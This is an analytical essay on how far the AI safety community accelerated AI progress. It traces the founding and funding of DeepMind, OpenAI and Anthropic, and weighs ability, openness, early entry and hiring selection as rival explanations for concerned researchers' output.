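Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers at University College London, and Suleyman was a friend of Hassabis's brother. The founders therefore didn't meet through the AI safety community, although Legg already had ties to it.

The community helped DeepMind's founders raise money. A common account is that they met the venture capitalist Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. According to the blog Millicosm's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

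Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, also report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. They describe a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where Hassabis saw a chessboard and knew he had something to talk about. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million). Both accounts depend on what people remembered years later, and they aren't fully independent because Hassabis spoke to both Mallaby and the reporters.

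Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting for a year, so he would presumably have looked for another way to reach Thiel if Yudkowsky hadn't helped. But Thiel probably valued an introduction from Yudkowsky more than most investors would have. A speaker biography from Southern Methodist University lists the Singularity Institute's AI research among the causes Thiel funds, although it dates from 2012 or later.

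Thiel's investment bought a large share of DeepMind. Pulse Nigeria calculated that his fund would have received about $164 million if Google paid $600 million for the company, which implies a stake of about 27%. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, had a much smaller stake than some accounts suggest. Correcting one of them on LessWrong, he wrote that his fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1%. LittleSis, a user-edited database, also lists the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures as an owner, so some of the money probably came from outside the safety community.

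All three founders seem to have been concerned about AGI from early on, though in different ways. Suleyman later pressed hardest for an ethics board. A LessWrong *Book review* of the same history quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared the view that AGI would be safest if a single group built it, and he imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre. He also told Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, that a colony on Mars would protect humanity only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk hadn't thought of this danger, and that he soon invested in DeepMind.

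Yudkowsky's help probably mattered most in the first two years. Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others would, but he had stopped by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. That autumn, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned their services after a breakthrough in image recognition. Baidu had offered $12 million before the auction, which Google won with a bid of $44 million. These companies wanted deep learning experts whether or not they expected AGI, so a DeepMind that started in 2013 might have found money without help from the safety community.

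Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered the founders more money but wouldn't accept their conditions, which were a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee AGI. Mallaby puts more weight on Google's ability to provide computing power, and on Hassabis's impression that Mark Zuckerberg was no more interested in AI than in virtual reality or 3D printing. If computing power was the deciding factor, the sale reflects the needs of an ambitious AI company more than its founders' concern about AGI.

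### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders left better evidence of what they believed, because some of them wrote it down at the time. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The people he thanked for reading drafts of the post and its sequel included Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

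Altman's emails to Musk, later exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show the same concern mixed with rivalry with Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In June he proposed a lab that would create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman knew that Musk worried about AI and may have written partly what Musk wanted to hear, but he had already expressed the concern publicly in his blog post.

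Much of the concern in these emails was about who would control AGI. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and warned that Musk's own demand for control could lead to one. People who fear that a rival will control AGI have more reason to build it first than people who mainly fear that nobody could control it.

Musk also had personal reasons for helping to found OpenAI. Metz and colleagues report that in July 2015 he quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, over whether AI would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk was also angry that Google had bought DeepMind, which he had tried to buy himself. A few weeks later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they announced OpenAI that December.

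DeepMind's ethics board, a safety measure, may have helped its new rival, OpenAI. The board first met on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX. Mallaby writes that Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans there and then used what they had learned to "double-cross" Hassabis. Hassabis had hoped that the best AI developers would work in a single team, but OpenAI's founding split them between two.

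Altman may have wanted to start an AGI lab even before these events. According to Dyos, Altman recalls that he "stalked" Sutskever at a 2014 conference, caught him in a hallway and pitched the idea. If Altman remembers the date correctly, the quarrel between Musk and Page brought the lab more money or an earlier start, but didn't give him the idea. Sutskever was in demand because he was one of the two students in Hinton's auction, so OpenAI's most important scientific recruit came from mainstream deep learning.

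Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came too late to explain the company's founding. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It expected the grant's main benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI, more than from the research the money would fund.

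OpenAI has said that its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The grant was therefore roughly a fifth of all donations, which is substantial for a young organisation. But after Musk left in 2018, OpenAI urgently needed more money, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, about seven times as much as all the donors had given.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

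On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had gotten many of "us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Altman is a good witness on OpenAI, since he was one of the people who decided to start it. His 2015 blog post is some evidence for his account, since it recommends *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that drew on Yudkowsky's ideas. He knew about DeepMind only second-hand, but the later histories are consistent with what he said. He couldn't know that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else, because that would require comparing Yudkowsky's influence with that of people such as Hinton, whose methods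 both companies used.

Altman also had something to gain. By 2023 Yudkowsky was one of the best-known critics of companies like OpenAI, and the remark made Yudkowsky look responsible for what he opposed. The line about the peace prize implied that accelerating AGI was good. On the other hand, Altman voluntarily gave away some of the credit for founding his own company. His 2025 anniversary essay for OpenAI doesn't mention Yudkowsky, but it doesn't name any of the founders either, so the omission means little.

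An admission by Yudkowsky would be more convincing, because it would count against him. One forum commenter claimed that Yudkowsky has made one, but the person who replied had only a vague memory of something similar.

The remark is fair evidence that Yudkowsky influenced some of these companies' founders, but much weaker evidence about how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result. Like Christiano's estimate of his own influence, it also concerns one very unusual person, so it is a poor guide to the community's average.

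### Anthropic

Anthropic has the closest ties to the safety community. Metz and colleagues report that about 15 engineers and scientists left OpenAI to found it in 2021. Five people familiar with the matter told them that Amodei and others had first asked OpenAI's board to remove Altman and left when this failed. In this account, Amodei was unhappy because the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial.

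In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was false that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that the disagreement was about how to do such things. Both versions are compatible with a serious dispute over safety, but neither suggests that the founders wanted to stop building powerful models.

People concerned about AGI also led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Tallinn led the first, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was then a prominent effective altruist, led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022. In 2023 the company accepted investments of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, more than eight times the total from the first two rounds.

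The effect of Anthropic's founding on AI progress is harder to judge. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have kept building large models and done much of the same work. But the split clearly added another competitor.

Anthropic may have sped up AI simply by existing, even when it was trying to be cautious. According to Mallaby's history, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had in fact chosen to wait. If the story is right, OpenAI's staff were correct that someone else could launch a chatbot but wrong about when.

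### Does founding a company count as capabilities work?

In the 2026 LessWrong exchange about whether the safety community still accelerates AI, one participant argued that helping to create AGI companies should count as capabilities work, and that by this measure the community has done "a very significant fraction" of all such work in the past decade. The participant warned that estimates of how much safety research speeds up AI will be badly wrong if they leave out the companies.

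This fits the broad definition of capabilities progress, which includes raising money for training runs. The three foundings also led to the field's leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have competed for the lead since 2023. That year, Google merged its main AI research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. He kept the job until August 2026, when he was handing over day-to-day control, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

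Founding a company adds only the progress that its staff wouldn't have made elsewhere. Suppose a company accounts for 25% of all AI progress, and its staff would have produced 80% as much if they had worked elsewhere. Founding it then added only 5%. If the safety community made up 1% of the field and deserved all the credit for the founding, it would have contributed 5 times its share of the field, compared with 25 times if it were credited with the company's whole output. If the staff would have produced only 20% as much elsewhere, the community would have contributed 20 times its share.

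Given these figures, it matters what the staff and investors would otherwise have done. Most of the companies' later capital came from technology firms that wanted better products. Many of their researchers had little interest in AGI's dangers, and some had little interest in AGI itself. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, many of these researchers would have worked for Google, Facebook or Microsoft, which had plenty of computing power.

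Google also had much of the technology that led to ChatGPT. It had invented the transformer, and it announced two chatbots, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on them, left Google and founded Character.AI. Its chatbot opened to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT came out. Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, there would therefore still have been chatbots, although perhaps none as popular as ChatGPT.

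A company can have the technology without being willing to spend heavily on it. Metz and colleagues report that even Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, doubted in 2022 that large language models could work. He told Altman and Brockman that he would remain sceptical until a model could do something like pass an Advanced Placement biology test. Five months later they returned with GPT-4, which answered 59 of 60 questions correctly. If well-informed people in the industry still had such doubts, OpenAI's founders probably put money and talent into something that others would have pursued later.

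DeepMind's history makes it harder to credit concern about AGI with this foresight, though such concern can lead to a well-funded company. Its leaders had taken AGI seriously since before OpenAI was founded, yet they underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind. Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's approach as "all brute force and no intelligence", in Mallaby's words.

Concern about AGI also may not have been why the founders wanted to build it. Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist who wants to surpass Newton and Einstein, and one forum commenter listed him, Sutskever, Hinton and Yann LeCun among the people who would have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed. If the commenter is right, the safety community deserves credit for an introduction that helped Hassabis get started, but it deserves little credit for his ambition.

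### Anthropic's rise as a test case

Anthropic started 11 years after DeepMind and more than five years after OpenAI. In March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' blind comparisons of their answers. Anthropic had reached the front of the field in about three years. The participant who argued that independent thinkers do a lot to accelerate AI attributed the company's rise partly to how seriously its staff take superintelligence.

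Talent is an obvious rival explanation, because several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3. Money is another, but investors often choose companies for their talent, so the two are hard to separate. For example, Dyos reports that when Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, he raised $1 billion within three months. Someone with a strong enough record can raise a lot of money before selling anything. Anthropic's founders had such a record, and they also knew wealthy people who shared their concern.

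Inflection AI, another late starter, is a slightly useful comparison for Anthropic. Suleyman, who has warned about AI's risks for years, co-founded it in 2022 and raised $1.3 billion the following year. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build the best models. A founder's concern and a large budget were therefore not enough to keep a late starter in that competition.

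A Chinese hedge fund started DeepSeek in 2023 with the stated goal of building AGI, but DeepSeek has said much less than Anthropic about catastrophe. It released its R1 model only months after OpenAI's o1 and claimed that R1 roughly matched o1's performance. A company can apparently catch up quickly by taking AGI seriously and hiring well, without being especially worried about it. But matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that concern is useless.

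OpenAI lost Amodei and other leaders of its scaling work in the split, but it had GPT-4 ready to show Gates in August 2022 and led the field for about a year after releasing the model in March 2023. By then, OpenAI could evidently build the best model in the world without Anthropic's founders. This doesn't mean they were replaceable in 2019, because OpenAI still had their methods and the colleagues they had trained.

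Anthropic's rise doesn't show whether its founders' beliefs about AGI helped, because an experienced team with enough money might have done the same without them. A better comparison would be with a team that had trained a model like GPT-3, had similar funding and cared little about AGI. No company fits that description well, partly because so few people had trained such a model.

### Imagining history without the companies

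In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant thought the safety community had brought AGI about five years closer "in expectation", while another gave only a 3% chance that the speedup was more than ten years. If the community made up 1% of the field over a decade, a five-year speedup would mean that its members advanced capabilities about 50 times as much as the average AI researcher, and a six-month speedup would mean about 5 times as much.

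A third participant gave the reasoning behind large estimates. In this account, the community helps to start companies that explicitly aim to build AGI. Their ambition makes it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, which would otherwise look foolish. That spending creates demand for better algorithms and chips sooner.

This participant accepted that AGI-minded research might have started ten years early, but expected that the rest of the world would have caught up. Video games would still have created a market for powerful graphics chips, which also suit neural networks. As computing became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a very large model, and eventually one of them would have convinced investors. Progress from then on would have been faster because the chips would have been better. The participant concluded that AGI would have arrived less than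 four years later than it will in our world.

This argument depends on how soon people without a strong belief in AGI would have tried. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train, and only believers would pay more than $1 million to train it. The cost has to halve about 3.3 times before anyone else tries. If only the price of computing falls, halving every two years, that takes about 6.6 years. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed every eight months, it takes about 20 months. But the shorter wait assumes that algorithms would improve just as quickly without the companies, which is part of what the argument is meant to establish.

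An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google still invents the transformer for translation, and cloud companies quietly sell language models for office work. The public doesn't notice these models until 2025. Companies then discover the benefits of scale and spend billions on training with 2027's chips. They mostly catch up with the most aggressive forecasts for our own world, but hardly anyone has worked on safety.

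The author says plainly that none of this is evidence, but some of the steps are better supported than others:

| Step in the imagined history | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Deep learning and the transformer arrive without the three companies | Strong evidence: Hinton's group and Google developed them for other purposes |
| Companies spend less on very large models at first | Some evidence: Gates and many researchers doubted that scaling would work |
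| Someone else eventually discovers the benefits of scale | Good evidence that they would, since Baidu measured similar trends in 2017, but little about when they would act |
| Cheaper chips then let the late starters catch up quickly | A plausible argument, with no comparable case to test it |
| Almost nobody works on safety | Mostly an assumption of the story |

The catch-up also relies on an invented event. In the story, the Dutch company ASML licenses its technology for making advanced chips to several other firms during the pandemic, so manufacturers can expand production quickly once demand rises. Without that licensing, companies that discovered scaling late might have had to wait years for enough chips. The delay would then be longer, and the safety community's effect on timelines would look larger.

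A similar disagreement came up in 2025, after an essay on LessWrong argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as accelerationists. Its author thought it plausible that nobody would have developed a product like ChatGPT without Amodei's scaling of GPT. A critic agreed that GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI without any direct safety benefit, but argued that it was better to scale language models early, because companies that started later would have had much more powerful chips and society would have had less time to adapt to each advance.

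The author objected that the race after ChatGPT had increased investment in chips, so without the race a late starter would have had less advanced chips. The critic accepted that AI chips had improved faster because of the boom, but still expected an early start to mean slower progress later. The author admitted not knowing how to model this properly. The size of any catch-up depends on how fast chips would have improved without the boom, and neither had an estimate of that.

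They disagreed less about the past. The critic, who was defending work at leading AI companies, said it was "definitely fair to say" that Anthropic's leaders had brought AGI closer by a significant amount, but thought one more employee at such a company would make very little difference. Both can be true, since a handful of founders could account for most of a community's effect.

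## Ability, openness and other explanations

Anthropic's founders had an exceptional record before they started the company, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from their beliefs. Similarly, even if researchers concerned about AGI have advanced AI far more per person than the average researcher, their concern may not have been the reason.

Concern about AGI and research output could be correlated even if concern has no effect on output, because a third factor, which statisticians call a confounder, could influence both. Ability is the most obvious confounder, since very able people may be more likely both to take arguments about AGI seriously and to do important research. Openness to unusual ideas is another. AGI-concerned researchers may also have achieved more because they entered a small field early, or because they worked at laboratories with far more money and computing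 power than most.

Several modest advantages can together make a group far more productive than average, because their effects multiply. If greater ability, early entry and a well-funded laboratory each double a group's output, its members produce eight times as much as the average researcher. Their belief about AGI would then need to add only 25% to bring their output to ten times the average.

### How much could ability explain?

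A few researchers usually achieve far more than the rest, so a reasonable model makes output grow exponentially with ability:

output = e^(b × z)

Here z is a person's ability, in standard deviations above the field's average, and b sets how steeply output rises with ability. If b is 1, each extra standard deviation multiplies output by about 2.7.

Suppose that AGI-concerned researchers are on average 1.5 standard deviations more able than the rest of the field, and that their ability varies just as much. Their output per head would then be e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the average, even though the model gives their beliefs no effect on output. If they were all exactly 1.5 standard deviations above average, the multiple would fall to 2.7, because the group would lack the extremely productive researchers who raise the field's average.

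The table shows how the multiple changes with the size of the gap and with b. The last column gives the multiple for a group made up of the most able 1% of the field, which is the highest multiple that ability alone could produce for a group of that size.

| Steepness (b) | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 1.5 | Ablest 1% of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
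| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 20 |

If b is 1, ability alone can't give 1% of the field a multiple of 10, even if the safety community consisted of the most able 1% of researchers. If b is 1.5, an ability gap of 1.5 standard deviations gives a multiple of nearly 10.

The model's results for individuals are just as sensitive to b. Christiano's guess about his own influence implied a multiple of about 60 in a field of 20,000. If b is 1, only about one researcher in 450,000 would have the ability to produce 60 times the average, so he would probably need some advantage besides ability. If b is 1.5, about one in 4,000 would, or five people in a field of that size.

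### What early test scores predict

The best evidence on how steeply output rises with ability comes from studies that tested young people and then followed their careers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) identified American children who scored in the top 1% on the SAT, a college entrance exam, by age 13. The exam was designed for much older students, so it could distinguish between very able children who would all have scored nearly full marks on an ordinary school test.

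In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 of these participants into four equal groups by their combined mathematical and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent or a scientific publication. *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, an article by Riot IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, gives odds ratios of 3.56 for doctorates and 3.01 for patents. Odds ratios slightly overstate the difference in probability here. If 5% of the bottom quarter had a patent, for example, an odds ratio of 3.01 would mean that about 14% of the top quarter did.

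Education could explain such a result if high scorers went to better universities. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 SMPY participants and compared those with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. At each degree level, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow add that similar findings hold after allowing for the quality of the university.

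Lubinski and Benbow found no threshold beyond which more ability stopped helping, even within the top 1%. This undermines one argument for belief as the explanation, that everyone at a leading AI laboratory is clever enough for differences in ability not to matter.

But very high ability is far from sufficient. Lubinski and Benbow also describe two groups of people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. By middle age, 15% of one group and 9% of the other had a patent. These rates are many times the 1% in the general population, but most people in both groups had patented nothing. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* argues that interests and lifestyle preferences matter too, so two equally able people can have very different careers.

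The SMPY figures allow a rough estimate of b. If the participants were typical of the top 1%, and ability follows a normal curve, the top and bottom quarters differed by about 0.7 standard deviations of the general population. Odds that triple over that distance would rise four- to fivefold over a full standard deviation, which corresponds to a b of about 1.5. But AI researchers vary less in ability than the general population. If their spread is half as wide, a difference of one standard deviation among them is half as large, and b falls to about 0.75. The estimate also treats having any patent as a measure of total output, even though one participant in these studies had 43 patents and others may have had a single trivial one.

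### Olympiad scores and later research

A study of mathematics competitions gives a lower estimate for ordinary output. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last appearance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, was between 1981 and 2000. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point out of a possible 42 was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.3% more citations.

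The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points, so a score one standard deviation higher corresponds to about 33% more papers and 59% more citations. This makes b in the model roughly 0.3 for papers and 0.5 for citations. A gap of 1.5 standard deviations then corresponds to only about 1.5 times as many papers and twice as many citations.

The true relationship between scores and later work is probably steeper, because luck affects performance in a short exam and weakens the measured link. Agarwal and Gaule also counted only mathematics publications, so a medallist who went to work on language models at OpenAI would count as having produced almost nothing.

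Ability also seems to matter more for exceptional achievements than for routine ones. Agarwal and Gaule found that gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics programmes. Only about 0.2% of the participants, or roughly nine people, have won the medal, so the comparison is based on very few cases. Winners must also be 40 or younger, which favours people who show their talent early.

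A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), avoids the age limit by looking at 126 scientific awards. It found that one in 56 mathematics gold medallists had won a major science prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists. The rate for gold medallists was at least 70 times that of people with first degrees from ten leading universities.

The estimated effect of ability on research output changes by more than a factor of ten depending on whether output is measured by papers or prizes. So it would be less surprising if AGI-concerned researchers had advanced capabilities many times more than the average AI researcher if AI progress depends on a few great discoveries than if it depends on the total amount of competent work.

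Agarwal and colleagues also mention that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had taken part in science olympiads. Three examples picked after they succeeded are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the suspicion that OpenAI recruited extraordinarily able people, whatever they thought about the dangers of AGI.

### Openness to unusual ideas

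Someone who is very open to strange ideas may be more likely both to worry about AGI and to try experiments that others would dismiss. Psychologists usually measure openness as one of five broad personality traits.

*A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (Feist, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies. *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits* (Matuschak) lists the differences for creative scientists, who were 0.31 standard deviations more open and 0.39 standard deviations more extraverted than their comparison group. These differences are small. A randomly chosen creative scientist would be more open than a randomly chosen less creative one about 59% of the time.

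Later research mostly supports the link between openness and creativity, but its strength depends on how creativity is measured. *Relationships of personality to differential conceptions of creativity* reviewed 96 studies and again found that openness and extraversion predict creativity. Personality explained up to eight times as much of the variation in creativity with some types of assessment as with others, and it explained more when people reported their own creativity than when outsiders rated it. Some of the link may therefore exist because open people like to describe themselves as creative. According to *How does personality predict success in writing, the visual arts, invention, music*, achievement in science is associated with intelligence and achievement in the arts with openness.

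A difference of 0.31 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between openness and creativity. If openness has the same correlation with the logarithm of research output, and the standard deviation of that logarithm is 1, then a group that is a full standard deviation more open produces only about 16% more per person. On these assumptions, openness can't explain a tenfold difference. It could matter much more if it occasionally leads someone to a neglected project that proves very valuable, since such cases would barely affect averages over ordinary scientists.

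### What surveys show about alignment researchers

None of the studies of ability or creativity above examined AI researchers separately. SMPY followed gifted children into all kinds of careers, and the first olympiad study measured success in mathematics. Research on creative personalities has often dealt with other professions. A list quoted in *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists* includes studies of psychologists, inventors, mathematicians, chemists and engineers, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s.

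The company AE Studio measured the personalities of alignment researchers, but not of other people in AI. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all through a post on LessWrong. The respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism.

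This comparison can't show that openness sets alignment researchers apart from other AI researchers, who may also be more open than the general population. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who worked on other problems. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the alignment researchers were slightly more open than the effective altruists, but the difference was not statistically significant. If openness makes people productive at AI research, the useful comparison would be with people such as engineers at Google, which the survey did not include.

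The respondents were also a poor sample of the people behind the main advances. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so the majority had joined the field well after GPT-3. Fewer than 15% had a strong appetite for risk, which doesn't fit the idea that concerned researchers achieve more because they like taking big risks.

In written answers to Berg and colleagues, which a language model summarised, researchers described their community as unusually intelligent and good at mathematics. The study did not test anyone's ability, and people's opinion of their own group is very weak evidence of it. Safety researchers had weaker knowledge of machine learning in Field's small survey, but this does not measure their ability, since such knowledge also depends on training.

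Existing data would allow a much better test of whether ability explains the difference. Olympiad results are public, and Agarwal and colleagues have compiled a database of 37,244 participants in five science olympiads. Someone could find those who went into AI, classify them by what they had written about AGI before their main work, and compare the contributions of concerned and unconcerned researchers with similar scores. If the concerned researchers had still achieved several times as much, the kind of ability that olympiads measure would not explain the difference.

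### Early arrivals and rich laboratories

People who join a field early have more years to contribute. Suppose two equally productive researchers join in 2012 and 2020, and someone adds up their achievements at the end of 2022. The first has worked for 11 years and the second for three, so the first's total is almost four times as large. Dividing by years worked would correct for this, but not for early researchers' better choice of problems or faster promotion to team leader.

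Richard Ngo writes in a forum comment that the best thinkers on AI safety are still disproportionately people who were around very early. He argues that few people who wait for social approval before taking an idea seriously can think clearly about it. He used to believe, at some level, that the early rationalists were just lucky to be more right about AI progress than academics were, but he now puts more weight on skill.

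Luck could also explain his observation. If several small groups held unusual views about AI in 2005, one of them was likely to look impressive by 2020, and its early members would now have the most experience and the best reputations. An outsider can't easily distinguish a person who was skilful enough to join early from one who became skilful through 15 years of practice with good colleagues.

Access to money and equipment is easier to separate from talent, at least in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule compared olympiad participants from different countries who had the same score. Those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries.

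Agarwal and Gaule couldn't identify the cause. Poor countries tend to have weaker universities, but their best students may also have more reason to choose a better-paid career. Resources probably matter more in AI than in mathematics, because a mathematician can often work with a pencil and a library, while training GPT-3 required thousands of processors. A researcher with access to OpenAI's processors in 2019 had an enormous advantage over an equally able researcher at a university.

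Unlike ability, early entry and access to a laboratory can result from a researcher's belief about AGI. In 2014, someone who expected AGI had a reason to join the field before others did and to look for a company trying to build it. If the belief led them to enter early, early entry is part of how it raised their output. A study that compared only people who entered in the same year and worked at the same place would then remove part of the effect it was trying to measure.

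### Who gets into a leading laboratory?

Many arguments about this subject look only at people who reached OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. This causes a further bias, because laboratories don't hire at random. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a laboratory. One in ten is exceptionally able, and one in ten is deeply concerned about AGI, with no connection between the two. The laboratory hires everyone who has at least one of these qualities:

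| Applicants | Number | Hired? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally able and concerned | 10 | Yes |
| Concerned only | 90 | Yes |
| Exceptionally able only | 90 | Yes |
| Neither | 810 | No |

Among the people hired, 10% of the concerned and all of the unconcerned are exceptionally able. If exceptionally able people produce ten units each and others produce one, the concerned staff average 1.9 units and the unconcerned average ten. A researcher who studied only this laboratory might conclude that concern makes people less productive, even though concern has no effect on anyone's output.

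Real laboratories are less extreme, but anything that helps a person get hired can create a false link of this kind. An applicant with good connections to the safety community might have been hired with a slightly weaker technical record, in which case a comparison within the laboratory would understate the effect of concern. The comparison would overstate the effect if unconcerned applicants instead got in with weaker records because they knew people at Google.

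In the example above, comparing the concerned staff with all 1,000 applicants avoids this bias. Both groups average 1.9 units, so concern correctly appears to have no effect. But a historian working from a list of celebrated safety researchers might count only the ten who were both concerned and exceptionally able, because they did the famous work. The concerned staff would then seem to average ten units each.

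Some evidence suggests that admission to an elite institution is a strong sign of talent. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% as children with 586 graduate students at leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, the two groups had achieved comparable and exceptional success. It would therefore be fairer to compare someone at OpenAI with people hired by equally selective employers than with the average AI researcher.

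### Hinton, Bengio and the order of events

Concern about AGI can't explain work that researchers did before they became concerned. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the history of AI, now warn that AI could be catastrophic. Hinton helped popularise backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks with many layers, in a 1986 paper, and he led the group behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Bengio worked on neural language models in the early 2000s. In 2014 he and two colleagues introduced a form of attention for machine translation, an idea the transformer later relied on.

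Neither Hinton nor Bengio treated catastrophe from AGI as an urgent problem until about 2023. That year, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and he told the New York Times that he had previously thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio called for a pause on training the most powerful systems and later shifted much of his research to safety. Their main contributions to capabilities came earlier, so concern about AGI can't explain those contributions.

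Their work on AI may even have led to their concern about AGI, rather than the reverse. Progress that their own work made possible seems to have convinced them that AGI was closer than they had thought. Ngo writes that the safety community convinced several of the most influential AI researchers of the risk from AGI, though he doesn't name them. If these researchers were already influential, their later concern is a sign of how persuasive the evidence had become, but it doesn't explain what had made them productive.

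Two such converts can greatly raise a group's average. Suppose that 100 people were concerned about AGI before their main work, and that each contributed exactly as much as the average AI researcher. If two late converts who each contributed 500 times as much join them, the group's average rises to almost 11 times that of AI researchers overall. Someone who classified people by their present views would find this large difference, but all of it would come from work the converts did before they held those views.

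Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have come to fear an AI catastrophe, while LeCun dismisses most such fears. This suggests that researchers can make great advances in AI without being concerned about AGI, although three people are too few to show whether concern helps.

During their most important work, all three believed that neural networks would succeed, which was an unpopular view. Their careers therefore fit the neglected-belief argument well, as long as the belief in question is about which methods work. They may also simply have been very able, since few scientists without great ability persist with an unfashionable method for decades and turn out to be right.

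Legg, Amodei and Christiano were each concerned about AGI before they made their main contributions, so concern could have been a cause. But their ability also came before those contributions. The order of events can rule out concern as a cause if it came after a researcher's achievements, but it cannot rule out ability, which is always there first.

### Equally able colleagues without the concern

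Comparing concerned researchers with unconcerned colleagues of similar ability at the same laboratory would hold money and equipment constant. At OpenAI, Alec Radford is probably the best-known candidate for such an unconcerned colleague. He worked there at the same time as Amodei, and his work on generative pre-training apparently had nothing to do with alignment. That work was at least as important to later language models as the scaling laws were, so concern made no obvious difference in this comparison.

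Kaplan, who helped lead the scaling laws project, is harder to classify. His own motives apparently had little to do with safety, which is evidence against the importance of concern about AGI, but the fact that Amodei recruited him is evidence for it.

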